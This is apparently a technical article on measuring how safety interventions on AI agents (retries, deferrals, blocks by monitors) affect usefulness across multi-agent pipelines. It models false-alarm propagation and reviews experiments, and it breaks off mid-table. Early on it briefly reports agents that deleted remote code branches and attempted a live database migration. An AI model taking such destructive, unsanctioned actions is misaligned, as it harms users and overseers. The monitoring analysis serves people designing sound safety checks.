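# Measuring the usefulness of AI agent pipelines when safety interventions affect later agents

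## Agent pipelines, safety interventions and the usual way of scoring usefulness

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model proposes a step, such as a web search or an edit to a file. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step. Developers now often assign several agents to one task, with some agents using the output of others. Such a set of agents is called a pipeline, and its dependency graph shows which agents need output from which others.

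Agents sometimes take harmful actions. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions one agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and another that attempted a migration on a live database. Safety checks catch some of these actions, but they also stop harmless work, keep other agents waiting, and cause some tasks to fail that would have succeeded. This lost usefulness is hard to measure in a pipeline because a check that changes one agent's output also changes the input of every agent that needs it.

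There is still little evidence on pipelines. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, report from talks with industry that organisations rarely connect agents deliberately. The main exception is coding, where commercial tools start worker agents under a coordinating agent. Most experiments on safety checks therefore use a single agent working in many steps. Some of their findings apply to pipelines because the agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, but these experiments have no other agents waiting while a check runs.

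### A running example

Suppose a user wants a small program that adds the right sales tax to orders from five countries. A manager agent splits the task among three subagents and assembles their results. The researcher looks up the tax rules and writes notes. The coder writes the program from the notes. The tester runs the program on sample orders and checks its answers against the rules in the notes.

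The dependencies can be drawn as arrows from the manager's plan to the researcher, from the researcher to the coder and the tester, from the coder to the tester, and from the tester to the manager's final assembly. The manager's planning and assembly are best drawn as two separate points, because otherwise the arrows would form a loop. An agent is upstream of another if the arrows lead from the first to the second, directly or through other agents, and the second is downstream of the first. For example, the coder and the tester are both downstream of the researcher. A branch is a point where one output goes to several agents, as the researcher's notes do. A join is a point where one agent needs several inputs, as the tester does.

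Real systems have these shapes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a central agent that delegates literature search, summarising, code prototyping and validation. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent creates subagents that search separately, combines their findings, and passes everything to a later agent that adds the citations. Dependencies can also be explicit rules. When several copies of Anthropic's coding tool run together, no agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete (Anthropic, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*).

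The agents in the example depend on each other more than vendors advise. OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before, and several agents when the work splits into independent parts. But the manager still has to combine those parts into one answer, so a check on any of them can delay or spoil the whole answer.

### What the next agent receives

An intervention is a safety measure that changes a run. The main kinds are resampling, deferral and blocking, which differ in what they pass on to later agents.

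Resampling, also called a retry, means discarding the notes and having the same model or another one write them again. The coder receives the new notes on time or slightly late. Language models generate text partly at random, so the new notes will differ from the originals in more than the flagged passage. They may use a different table of rates or leave out an exemption. The tester then has two changed inputs, the new notes and the program the coder writes from them.

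Deferral means holding the notes until a person or a more trusted system decides on them. If they are approved, the coder receives exactly what the researcher wrote, only later. The delay may also affect agents that don't need the notes. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes approvals that pause a run until someone accepts or rejects an action. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a request from a nested agent appears on the outer run, which the developer then has to resume, so a pending decision about the researcher can also stop the manager.

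Blocking means refusing to let an output or action take effect. If the check blocks the notes, the coder receives nothing, so neither the coder nor the tester can start. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a failed check raises an error and halts execution. The check in Claude Code blocks single actions and returns the reason to the agent, with an instruction to look for a safer way. A researcher blocked from opening one database can then still deliver notes from another, and the coder receives them as it would after a retry.

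The same product also passes some outputs on with a warning attached. When a manager agent delegates work, Anthropic's check can refuse the delegation, but when the subagent returns its results, the check can only add a warning before them. Reid and colleagues recommend testing pipelines with corrupted outputs, delayed responses and unavailable subagents. These are faults rather than safety measures, but both can leave a downstream agent in much the same situations, with an input that is changed, late or missing.

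### Usefulness, and what interventions use up

An intervention policy is the rule for when and how to intervene throughout a run. Usefulness is how well whole tasks are completed under a given policy, usually measured as the share that succeed. It has to be measured on whole tasks because an agent can do its own part well and the task can still fail. For example, if a coder writes flawless code from wrong tax rates, the user still gets a program that overcharges customers.

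To measure a policy's effect, researchers run the same tasks with interventions and without them (the baseline run). *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) sorts these pairs of runs by outcome. A recovery is a task that fails in the baseline run and succeeds with interventions; a disruption is the reverse. With 6 recoveries and 9 disruptions in 100 tasks, the success rate falls by 3 percentage points, although the policy changed the outcome of 15 tasks. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) found this partial cancelling of gains and losses in single agents that received written prompts while they worked, with no consistent improvement overall.

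Intervention cost is what an intervention uses up or destroys. It comes in several forms, and they do not share a unit:

- Lost successes, which are the disruptions just described.
- Computation, for the check itself and for anything an agent has to do again. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.
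- Waiting, by the user and by every agent downstream.
- Human time. This is scarcer than it looks, since repeated approval requests wear reviewers down, and Reid and colleagues advise setting a limit on each reviewer's load.
- Discarded work: the rejected output, and whatever downstream agents had already built on it.

Reducing one often increases another. A developer can run a check before an agent starts, which adds a delay, or alongside the agent, which saves time but wastes the agent's work whenever the check fails. OpenAI recommends the first where starting the agent is expensive or risky, and the second where speed matters more. A success rate alone doesn't show these trade-offs. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) makes this point with interventions meant to improve performance rather than safety. It plots the change in score against the change in tokens, the units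 of text that a model processes. One 2,603-word set of added instructions raised token use by a median of 195%.

### Why stopping harmless work costs something

A false alarm is an intervention on an output that was acceptable. Suppose the researcher's notes are correct and harmless, but they quote a web address that the check wrongly flags as a leak of private data, which triggers a retry. The retry prevents no harm. It discards the first notes, uses more computation to produce a second set, and makes the coder wait. The second set may also be worse. If the first notes were good enough for the task to succeed, a retry can at best return the run to where it already was.

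The size of this loss depends heavily on the agent. Vasudev and colleagues gave single agents a separate model that predicted failure and triggered a retry or a warning, at most three times per run. Although the predictor was accurate by the usual measures, success fell by 26 percentage points for one underlying model and hardly changed for another.

Anthropic reports that its check in Claude Code has a false positive rate, the fraction of harmless actions blocked, of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions. At that rate, a run with 250 harmless actions would have one false alarm on average. According to the post, each false alarm sets the agent back by "a single retry", after which it usually finds another path. That description is reasonable for one agent with time to spare, but it leaves out anything other agents lose while they wait or when the other path leads to a different result.

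Automatic blocking is now common enough for these small losses to matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. The figure does not separate false alarms from justified blocks.

### The usual score and its assumption

To compare policies, researchers commonly fold success and cost into one number. In its simplest form:

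net effect = (S₁ − S₀) − c × N

Here S₁ is the share of tasks that succeed with interventions, S₀ is the share that succeed in the baseline runs, N is the average number of interventions per run, and c is a fixed penalty per intervention, in the same units as S₁ and S₀. If success drops from 80% to 78%, with 1.5 interventions per run and a penalty of 0.01 each, the net effect is −0.02 − 0.015, or −0.035.

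Versions of this approach appear in different fields. *UniIntervene* (2026), on training robots with human help, maximises task reward minus a penalty for each human intervention. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent's outcome score and subtracts a penalty for intervening and another for each step.

The first part of the formula works for pipelines because it compares whole runs, and so includes all of an intervention's downstream effects, whether or not anyone can trace them. Since it already includes lost successes, c should leave them out to avoid counting them twice. The second part multiplies a count by a fixed amount, which assumes that each intervention has a constant effect, regardless of where it falls in the pipeline or what other interventions the run contains. This independence assumption holds in some cases, such as a reviewer's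 flat fee per decision, but it generally fails for effects that pass from one agent to later ones.

In the tax program example, suppose that 80 of 100 runs succeed without interventions. A check can block the researcher's notes, the coder's program, or both, and a blocked run fails. In ten of the successful runs, the harmless web address appears in the notes and the coder copies it into the program, so either check would raise a false alarm.

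| Checks switched on | Blocks in 100 runs | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 |
| Notes only | 10 | 70 |
| Program only | 10 | 70 |
| Both | 10 | 70 |

With both checks switched on, there are 10 blocks and 10 lost successes, whereas adding the results from testing each check separately would give 20 of each. When the first check blocks the notes, the coder never starts, so there is no program for the second check to inspect. This is an example of interference, in which intervening at one point changes the effect of intervening at another, or the need to.

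Adding the losses from separate interventions can also underestimate their combined effect. Suppose the run takes 30 minutes, the user's deadline is an hour, and each deferral lasts 20 minutes. Deferring only the notes or only the program makes the run 50 minutes long, so the task still succeeds. Deferring both makes it 70 minutes long, and the task fails. If the two deferred agents worked in parallel, the waits would overlap and the task would succeed. Calculating these effects for longer chains requires a probability model.

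Existing systems violate the assumption too. In Claude Code, three blocks in a row or twenty in a session end the automatic mode, and the run goes to a person or, if no one is available, stops. The first two blocks in a row may each lead to a retry, but the third can end the run. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiments, interventions were limited to three, so an early false alarm used up one that a later error might have needed. The value of intervening also varies between moments that look equally dangerous. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test suites, when the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over to an expert was the best choice in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%.

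Separate accounting is easier to defend when the environment can be reset between attempts. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) scores a sequence of corrective attempts by its success rate minus a penalty for cost above a free allowance. Each attempt happens only if the previous ones failed, and the score adds up the cost of the attempts actually made. Resetting the environment lets every attempt start from the same state, so earlier attempts leave nothing behind that could disturb later ones. Working pipelines seldom allow this. For example, the coder may already have written half the program from the notes by the time a check rejects them.

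### Two questions about cost

The total effect of an intervention policy on success is a separate quantity from the share due to each intervention. The total can be read directly from the table as the difference between the top and bottom rows. With both checks on, the pipeline succeeds ten fewer times per hundred runs. Estimating this total requires enough runs of each kind, but no assumption about independence.

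The second question has no such direct answer. Each check used alone reduces successes by ten, which would add up to a loss of twenty. Switching off either check while the other stays on recovers no successes, so this method attributes no loss to either one. The actual loss was ten. Dividing a joint loss requires a rule and evidence about combinations that the ordinary runs didn't include. One such rule is the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's added effect over all the orders in which contributors could join.

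Even then, an agent's share under one kind of intervention may not hold for another. *Agents that Matter* (2026) computed Shapley values for intervening on each agent in several multi-agent systems. In a programming test, the coder had the largest effect when the experimenters removed it or replaced its model, yet improving its instructions raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03.

A team choosing between complete policies needs to answer the first question, while a team deciding which check in its existing policy to relax needs to answer the second. A single measurement could mislead the second team. In the tax program example, switching off the check on the notes recovers none of the ten lost tasks, because the check on the program then blocks the same runs.

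## Probability models of how an intervention's effect travels

Developers can measure how often a check raises a false alarm on a single agent. To work out how these false alarms affect whole runs, they need a model of how the effects combine along the dependency graph. The simplest case is a chain in which each agent works from the previous agent's output and any false alarm ends the run.

### A chain that any false alarm can end

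Let f be the false alarm rate per agent, the probability that a check stops an acceptable output. Suppose that false alarms are independent, meaning that an alarm on one agent makes an alarm on another neither more nor less likely. A run with n agents whose outputs are all acceptable then gets past every check with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

If each check wrongly stops 2% of good outputs (f = 2%), a good run passes the checks on all ten agents with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. The checks therefore end 18.3% of good runs.

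Without assuming independence, the rates per agent only put bounds on the share of good runs with at least one false alarm. If each of n agents has a false-alarm rate of f, that share is between f and n × f. For ten agents at 2%, it is 2% if all the alarms occur on the same runs and 20% if no two occur on the same run. Testing each check on its own would give the same ten rates in both cases, and the same average of 0.2 alarms per run. A fixed penalty per alarm would therefore penalize both pipelines equally, although one loses ten times as many good runs as the other.

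Share of good runs that get past every check, with f = 2%:

| Agents in the chain | All alarms fall on the same runs | Independent alarms | Alarms never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.0% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| 30 | 98.0% | 54.5% | 40.0% |

In short chains, assuming that alarms are independent gives close to the largest possible loss of successful runs, because independent alarms rarely coincide. Alarms in real pipelines probably coincide more often, since agents copy material from each other. In the tax program example, each check alone would stop 10 of the 80 runs that would otherwise succeed (12.5%). If the checks were independent, about 61 runs would succeed with both on (80 × 0.875²). The actual number is 70, because both checks react to the same web address and so stop the same 10 runs.

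The multiplication becomes exact if developers measure each rate only on runs that have passed all the earlier checks. In the example, the check on the program never fires on such runs, so the calculation is 80 × 0.875 × 1 = 70. However, these rates apply only to one combination of checks. If the team switches off the check on the notes, the rate at which the program check fires rises from zero to 12.5%.

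A false alarm can also make the next one more likely. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a check for an AI agent that schedules machine maintenance. The check compares each new estimate of a machine's remaining life with the last few estimates it accepted. Rejected estimates don't join that history, so if the prediction has really changed, the check compares later estimates with outdated values and may reject them too. With a threshold that ignored this feedback and aimed for 5% false alarms, the check flagged 14.0% of harmless readings in one dataset. When the researchers instead set the threshold using complete machine histories, the check flagged 2.7% of harmless readings across the full test collection. Their guarantee covers the average machine, and an individual machine can do much worse.

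Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, also work with whole runs, though for the output of a single language model. They count a safe run as one false alarm if the monitor fires at any step. With 99 safe runs for calibration and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, their basic rule picks the most sensitive threshold that flags at most four of those runs. The rule works however alarms within a run depend on each other, but it assumes that future runs resemble the calibration runs, so a pipeline's developers would have to recalibrate after replacing an agent.

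Even an accurate rate for whole runs doesn't determine the intervention cost. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors that can stop a robot when they predict failure. One had a false alarm rate of only 2.3%, but its estimated intervention cost was still positive. Another raised its alarms so late that stopping the robot could save little running time.

### What a retry saves, and what it uses up

Suppose a false alarm triggers a retry instead of ending the run, and the retry restores a good output with probability 0.8. A good run is then lost at a given agent only if there is a false alarm and the retry fails, which happens with probability 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. If these failures are independent across ten agents, 96.1% of good runs survive, up from 81.7% without retries. If they are not independent, the share of good runs lost can be anywhere from 0.4% to 4%.

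If each retry has an independent 80% chance of clearing the alarm, a second retry cuts the loss per agent to 0.08% and raises survival to 99.2%. But the 80% might instead be an average over two kinds of alarm, with four in five clearing on any retry and one in five never clearing. For example, if the researcher has to cite the web address that triggers the alarm, every new version of the notes will contain it. If the alarms are split this way, a second retry doesn't help, and survival stays at 96.1%.

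The amount of work a retry discards depends on how far the run has got. If each agent waits for the check on its input, a retry repeats one agent's step, and a ten-agent run repeats 0.2 steps on average. If the alarms arrive only after the whole chain has finished, a retry of the first agent repeats all ten steps, a retry of the second repeats nine, and so on. The average is then about 0.02 × (10 + 9 + … + 1), or 1.1 steps, ignoring the few runs with several alarms. Late checks therefore cause more than five times as much repeated work, even though the false alarm rate and the success of the retries are the same in both cases.

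### Branches and joins

At a join, the loss depends on how many inputs the agent can do without. Suppose that three subagents report to a manager agent and that each report independently gets past its check with probability 0.9. If the manager needs every report, it can proceed in 0.9³, or 72.9%, of runs. If any two reports are enough, the figure is 97.2%, and if a single one is enough, it is 99.9%. The same checks can therefore be expensive or almost free, depending on what the manager does with an incomplete set. (Waiting follows another rule, since an agent that needs every input has to wait for the slowest.)

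Branches complicate the calculation because several inputs can depend on the same earlier agent. In the tax program example, the tester needs both the notes and the program. With a 2% chance of a block at each of the two agents, the notes arrive in 98% of runs and the program in 96.0%. The tester has both in 96.0% of runs, since the program can't exist without the notes. Multiplying the two figures would give 94.1%, because it counts the risk to the notes twice.

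When an agent needs only one of its inputs, ignoring a source that those inputs share makes the pipeline look more reliable than it is. Suppose two researchers work from one plan, a later agent needs only one researcher's notes, and each of the three outputs (the plan and the two sets of notes) has a 2% chance of being blocked. Each set of notes then arrives in 96.0% of runs. Treating the two sets as independent gives a 99.8% chance that at least one arrives. The true figure is 98.0%, because a block on the plan removes both.

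In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how planted factual errors affected six ways of organising agents, each with three underlying models. When the same error reached every agent that read the shared input, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When it reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. A bad retry at a branch also gives several agents the same faulty input, although the experiments tested errors rather than interventions.

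Accepting any available input has a drawback of its own. A common rule for errors at a join, called noisy-OR, gives each wrong input a separate chance of misleading the receiving agent:

probability of being misled = 1 − (1 − βe₁)(1 − βe₂)(1 − βe₃)

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the probabilities that each input is wrong, and β is the probability that the agent adopts an error it receives. If each input is wrong 10% of the time and β is 0.5, errors mislead an agent with one input in 5% of runs and an agent with three inputs in 14.3%. Extra inputs therefore protect a run against blocks but also make it more likely that an error misleads the agent.

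### False claims in a chain of four agents

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, used the multiplication rule to predict how many false claims get past a series of checks. In their pipeline, a researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency without seeing the filings. They altered 346 figures in the researcher's output across 140 questions and tracked them through the later stages.

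Their model is a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A false figure starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and ends up in a state they call invisible. The checks at the three handovers miss 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures, respectively. The share rises because the checks compare numbers with reference values, and a false cost figure is harder to recognise once it has become a growth rate in a paragraph about market pressures.

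| | Planted figures that survive | Reports free of them | Quality score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| One check at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| Checks between agents | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

The survival figures are shares of the planted claims, not of runs. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference between the last two rows to timing, but the check at the end also couldn't correct the false figures it detected, because no agent came after it. The checks between agents passed corrections on. A separate test gives better evidence for early checks. A language model looking for suspicious figures without reference data found 72.0% of the planted figures in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the final report.

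The checks between agents intervened 266 times, and only one intervention rejected a correct value. This doesn't give the false alarm rate f, which is the share of all the true figures inspected that the checks rejected. The larger problem was that in 87 of the 266 cases, the check removed the false figure but the next agent didn't use the correction, which left a gap in the report.

The quality scores are harder to interpret. They measure internal consistency, so a report with a false figure in it can still score well. Reports also scored 0.28 points higher with the check at the end, although that check couldn't change them. Differences of about that size may therefore be noise, including the 0.23-point drop between having no checks and having checks between agents.

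Multiplying the three escape rates predicts that 10.6% of false figures survive, but the measured rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to reformatted numbers that the checks failed to match, but their results also suggest that the checks overlap. The first check caught 75.4% of the planted figures (about 261), and all three together caught 76.9% (about 266), so the later checks caught only about 5 of the 85 that the first had missed. If the checks were independent, the later two would have caught more than half of those 85. As with false alarms, each later check's rate must be measured on what earlier checks let through before the rates are multiplied.

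The prediction is still fairly close because a second error offsets the first. The checks missed 23.1% of the false figures, but agents drop some false figures even without a check. In the runs without checks, 39.3% disappeared. The formula would fit less well for a pipeline whose agents dropped fewer false figures.

Agents can also correct each other. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran chains of two or three agents in which each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. Over three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. As individual claims passed from one agent to the next, the later agent corrected or weakened them in 54.6% of cases, amplified them in 7.3%, and deleted or overcorrected them in 15.2%. The deletions and overcorrections may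 explain the lower accuracy. In such a chain, a check may trigger a retry for an error that a later agent would have corrected.

### Predicting the whole from local measurements

Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, makes predictions from measurements of how each agent responds to changed input. They run the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and a language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs. They use many such pairs to estimate how strongly each agent passes differences on. They then multiply these strengths along each path and add the products to predict the effect on the final output.

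In a simplified version with one number per arrow, suppose the coder passes on 0.5 of any difference in the notes, and the tester passes on 0.8 of any difference in the program and 0.3 of any difference in the notes. The total effect of the notes on the test results is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3, or 0.7, so the predicted difference in the test results is 0.28 when the notes differ by 0.4. The full method uses separate scores for four types of error and lets one type turn into another.

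REPA ranks effects well but predicts their sizes much less accurately. Across experimental conditions, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.83 to 0.85 for the three underlying models, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A regression that predicted the final output directly from the planted error, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.36 to 0.58. REPA's average error in predicting size was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten subject areas, REPA's average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49.

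The scoring also had a weakness, because the language model that compared the runs received a description of the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence.

The paired runs are the most useful part of the method for studying interventions. A developer could similarly compare runs that use the original notes with runs that use retried notes. But REPA's scores measure how much an output changes, and a changed output may be just as good. A team could use the scores to decide which agents' retries to study first, but would still have to count successes and failures to measure any loss of usefulness.

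*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) introduces IE-Prop, a method that predicts errors directly. It learns two effects for each message, one for when the sender was correct and one for when it was wrong. Either effect can raise or lower the receiving agent's risk of error, whereas under noisy-OR a wrong input can only raise it. IE-Prop weights the two effects by the sender's estimated risk and adds the result to the receiver's log-odds of error, the logarithm of the odds that its output is wrong.

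Suppose the coder's output alone suggests log-odds of −2, a risk of about 12%. The exchange with the researcher adds 1.5 if the notes are wrong and subtracts 0.5 if they are right. If the notes have a 20% chance of being wrong, the adjustment is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.5, or −0.1, and the coder's risk falls to 11%. If that chance is 60%, the adjustment is +0.7 and the risk rises to 21%. If the coder had visibly spotted and repaired a mistake in the notes, the effect for wrong notes could also be negative.

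Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on systems of four small models. They measured how often it assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong final answer than to a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. On mathematics and medical questions, IE-Prop beat a predictor that saw only the final agent's text and uncertainty in 46 of 54 settings, by about 0.05 on average. Its scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.89, so in some settings it did no better than guessing. In chains, carrying risk forward from agents further upstream raised the average score from 0.631 to 0.655. The method did worse on types of question absent from its training data.

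IE-Prop needs the receiver's output before it can score a message, so it can help a team choose which finished runs to repeat, but the team can't use it to decide whether to let the notes through. Its two effects are also associations rather than causes. In systems where a final agent summarised the work of several specialists, predictions improved on average when the researchers swapped the labels for correct and incorrect senders. The learned effects evidently didn't match their definitions in the model, so a team can't use them to predict what would happen if a check replaced wrong notes with right ones.

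### Loops and agents that adapt

Many pipelines contain loops, such as a tester that sends faulty code back to the coder. If the number of rounds is fixed, a developer can remove the loop by drawing each call to an agent as a separate point in the graph, as Yu and colleagues do. IE-Prop also requires a graph without loops.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model loops directly, with equations like those for the spread of a disease. For one false claim, they track the probability sᵢ(t) that agent i has adopted it by round t:

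sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β sⱼ(t))]

An agent that has adopted the claim abandons it with probability δ in each round. An agent that hasn't may adopt it from any agent j that it reads, according to the noisy-OR rule in square brackets. A rare claim starts to spread if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A), the spectral radius of the graph, measures how strongly its connections feed back. It is 3 for four agents that all read one another and 0 for any graph without loops, such as a chain. A value of 0 doesn't make a pipeline safe, because a claim can still travel to the end of a chain.

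For agents that read one another freely, the best fit to the experiments was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With four such agents, βρ(A) is 1.11, far above δ. Xie and colleagues intend message checks to lower β and forced corrections to raise δ. To prevent early growth by lowering β alone, a check would have to reduce it from 0.37 to below 0.009. Spread also depends on where the error starts. In one system with a central agent, a claim planted in that agent always reached the whole system, while one planted in an outer agent led to a 9.7% infection rate.

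Stopping a claim from spreading doesn't guarantee a usable result. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a check on whole messages kept the planted claim out of the final result in 79% of runs, but only 11% of runs produced a usable result without the claim. Their own system, which removes single claims and sends them back for rewriting, produced usable, claim-free results in 88% of runs in its fastest mode and 93% in its strictest. The strictest mode took 218 seconds and used 57,610 tokens per usable result, compared with 150 seconds and 21,227 tokens in the fastest mode. All these runs contained a planted claim, so the figures don't show how often the system would spoil the result of a run without one.

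Xie and colleagues warn against using the spread condition as a calibrated predictor. The equations also keep β and δ constant, but real agents change their behaviour during a run. After one block, the researcher may write more cautiously, which lowers the chance of another alarm, but it may also leave out a tax rate the coder needs. Rates measured before the block would then no longer apply.

An intervention can also change the graph. If a check blocks the notes, the manager may assign a second researcher, split the question differently or look up the rates itself. Each choice adds points and arrows that weren't in the baseline run, so there are no measured rates for them. Yu and colleagues leave such changing workflows to future work. For now, to learn how a check affects an adaptive pipeline, a developer has to run the whole pipeline with the check on and off.

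## Experiments that switch retries and warnings on and off

Comparing whole runs with and without interventions doesn't require a model of how the interventions' effects spread through the run. Vasudev and colleagues made this comparison using single agents and a separate model that predicts failure, which they call a critic. When the critic put the probability of failure above 0.6, one version of the system undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. The other version let the action stand and added a warning that it might lead to failure.

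### Counting recoveries and disruptions

The paired outcomes fit into a two-by-two table. These are the results for one set of 100 questions attempted by Qwen-3-8B, a small open model:

| | Fails with interventions | Succeeds with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in the baseline run | 35 | 7 (recoveries) |
| Succeeds in the baseline run | 11 (disruptions) | 47 |

Three rates summarise the table. The baseline failure rate p is the share of all tasks that fail in the baseline run, here 42%. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that turn into successes, 7 out of 42, or 17%. The disruption rate d is the share of baseline successes that turn into failures, 11 out of 58, or 19%.

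Recoveries make up p × r of all tasks, and disruptions make up (1 − p) × d. The change in the success rate is the difference:

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

In the example this is 0.07 − 0.11, a loss of 4 percentage points. The change is positive when p·r is greater than d − p·d, which rearranges to

p > d / (r + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. In the example it is 53%, but the agent failed only 42% of the time, so the interventions did more harm than good.

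The more often a pipeline already succeeds, the smaller the share of successes an intervention policy can disrupt without lowering the overall success rate. If a pipeline succeeds in 80% of runs, as in the tax program example, there are four successes for every failure. A policy that recovers 12% of the failures therefore lowers the success rate if it disrupts more than 3% of the successes.

On the runs used to measure r and d, the break-even condition is equivalent to recoveries outnumbering disruptions. It becomes a prediction only when a team measures the rates in a small pilot and applies them to other tasks. Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot, and tried one on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with r about 12% and d about 56%. This failure rate is above the break-even rate of 0.56 / 0.68, or about 82%, so the formula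 predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points.

Interventions helped on the full set of 202 tasks, as expected from the pilot, but by much less. With the full set's baseline failure rate of 94%, the pilot's r and d imply a gain of about 8 points. Undoing actions gained 1 to 2 points, and warnings gained up to 2.8. The pilot's estimate of d may be unreliable because an 11% success rate on 50 tasks left only about five successes per repetition to disrupt. The value of r may also change when tasks get harder.

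### Results for three agents

The critic was a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of scoring a random step from a failing run as riskier than a random step from a successful run. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

Vasudev and colleagues tested three agents on ALFWorld, on HotPotQA (questions that require combining facts from several documents) and on GAIA (assistant tasks that use web search and other tools). The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over repeated runs, when the critic's raw probabilities triggered the interventions.

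| Tasks | Model | Baseline | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

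MiniMax-M2.1's 26-point fall on HotPotQA is far too large to be noise. Qwen-3-8B's 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld is much less certain. Its p-value, the probability of a gain at least this large if warnings had no effect, was 0.014. If this value has not already been corrected for testing four variants of the intervention, it narrowly misses the 0.0125 threshold that a standard correction would require. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence only of the effect's direction.

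They attribute the difference between models partly to how often the critic intervened. Rescaling the critic's probabilities to match observed failure rates cut interventions on GLM-4.7 from 2.50 to 0.73 per task but hardly changed the number for MiniMax-M2.1. Intervention frequency can't be the main explanation, because the two models received similar numbers of interventions before the rescaling (2.50 and 2.78 per task), yet undoing actions left GLM-4.7's success on HotPotQA unchanged. The models evidently respond differently to the same treatment.

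The high AUROC may also reflect the critic's ability to recognise hard tasks rather than runs that have gone wrong. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents, with several attempts at each task. A predictor that knew only how often an agent solved a task on its other attempts scored 0.97 across all tasks. When it had to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task, it scored 0.50, no better than guessing. A critic that recognises hard tasks can therefore score well even if it can't predict whether a new attempt would go better than the current one. Vasudev and colleagues don't report their critic's score on attempts at the same task.

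### How one retry leads to another

One HotPotQA question asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. Qwen-3-8B had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, at its first step. The critic intervened, and the agent searched instead of answering. The critic then intervened on the search, and the cycle continued until the agent ran out of steps without submitting an answer.

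The second intervention happened only because of the first, so this is interference within a single agent. The first intervention also did much more harm than the later ones, because it turned a finished task into an unfinished one, while they mostly used up steps on a run that was already going badly.

Such cascades seem to account for much of the collapse of MiniMax-M2.1. On HotPotQA, the share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A single intervention could also cause a failure without a cascade. When Qwen-3-8B was asked whether two novelists had each published more than 15 bestsellers, it responded to one intervention by returning a line of code instead of "yes".

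Vasudev and colleagues report that every disruption they observed on HotPotQA began with an intervention in the first two steps, on a run that would have succeeded almost immediately. They therefore recommend not intervening in those steps. But this advice depends on the task, because allowing only late interventions on ALFWorld removed the gain. Success rates there were 4.3% for undoing actions and 5.8% for warnings, against a baseline of 5.8%.

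### Random timing, a perfect critic and a second full run

To find out how much the critic's timing mattered, Vasudev and colleagues replaced it with simple rules. These are the results for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, with every rule using undo and retry:

| When to intervene | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0 |
| On a random 20% of steps | 48.3 |
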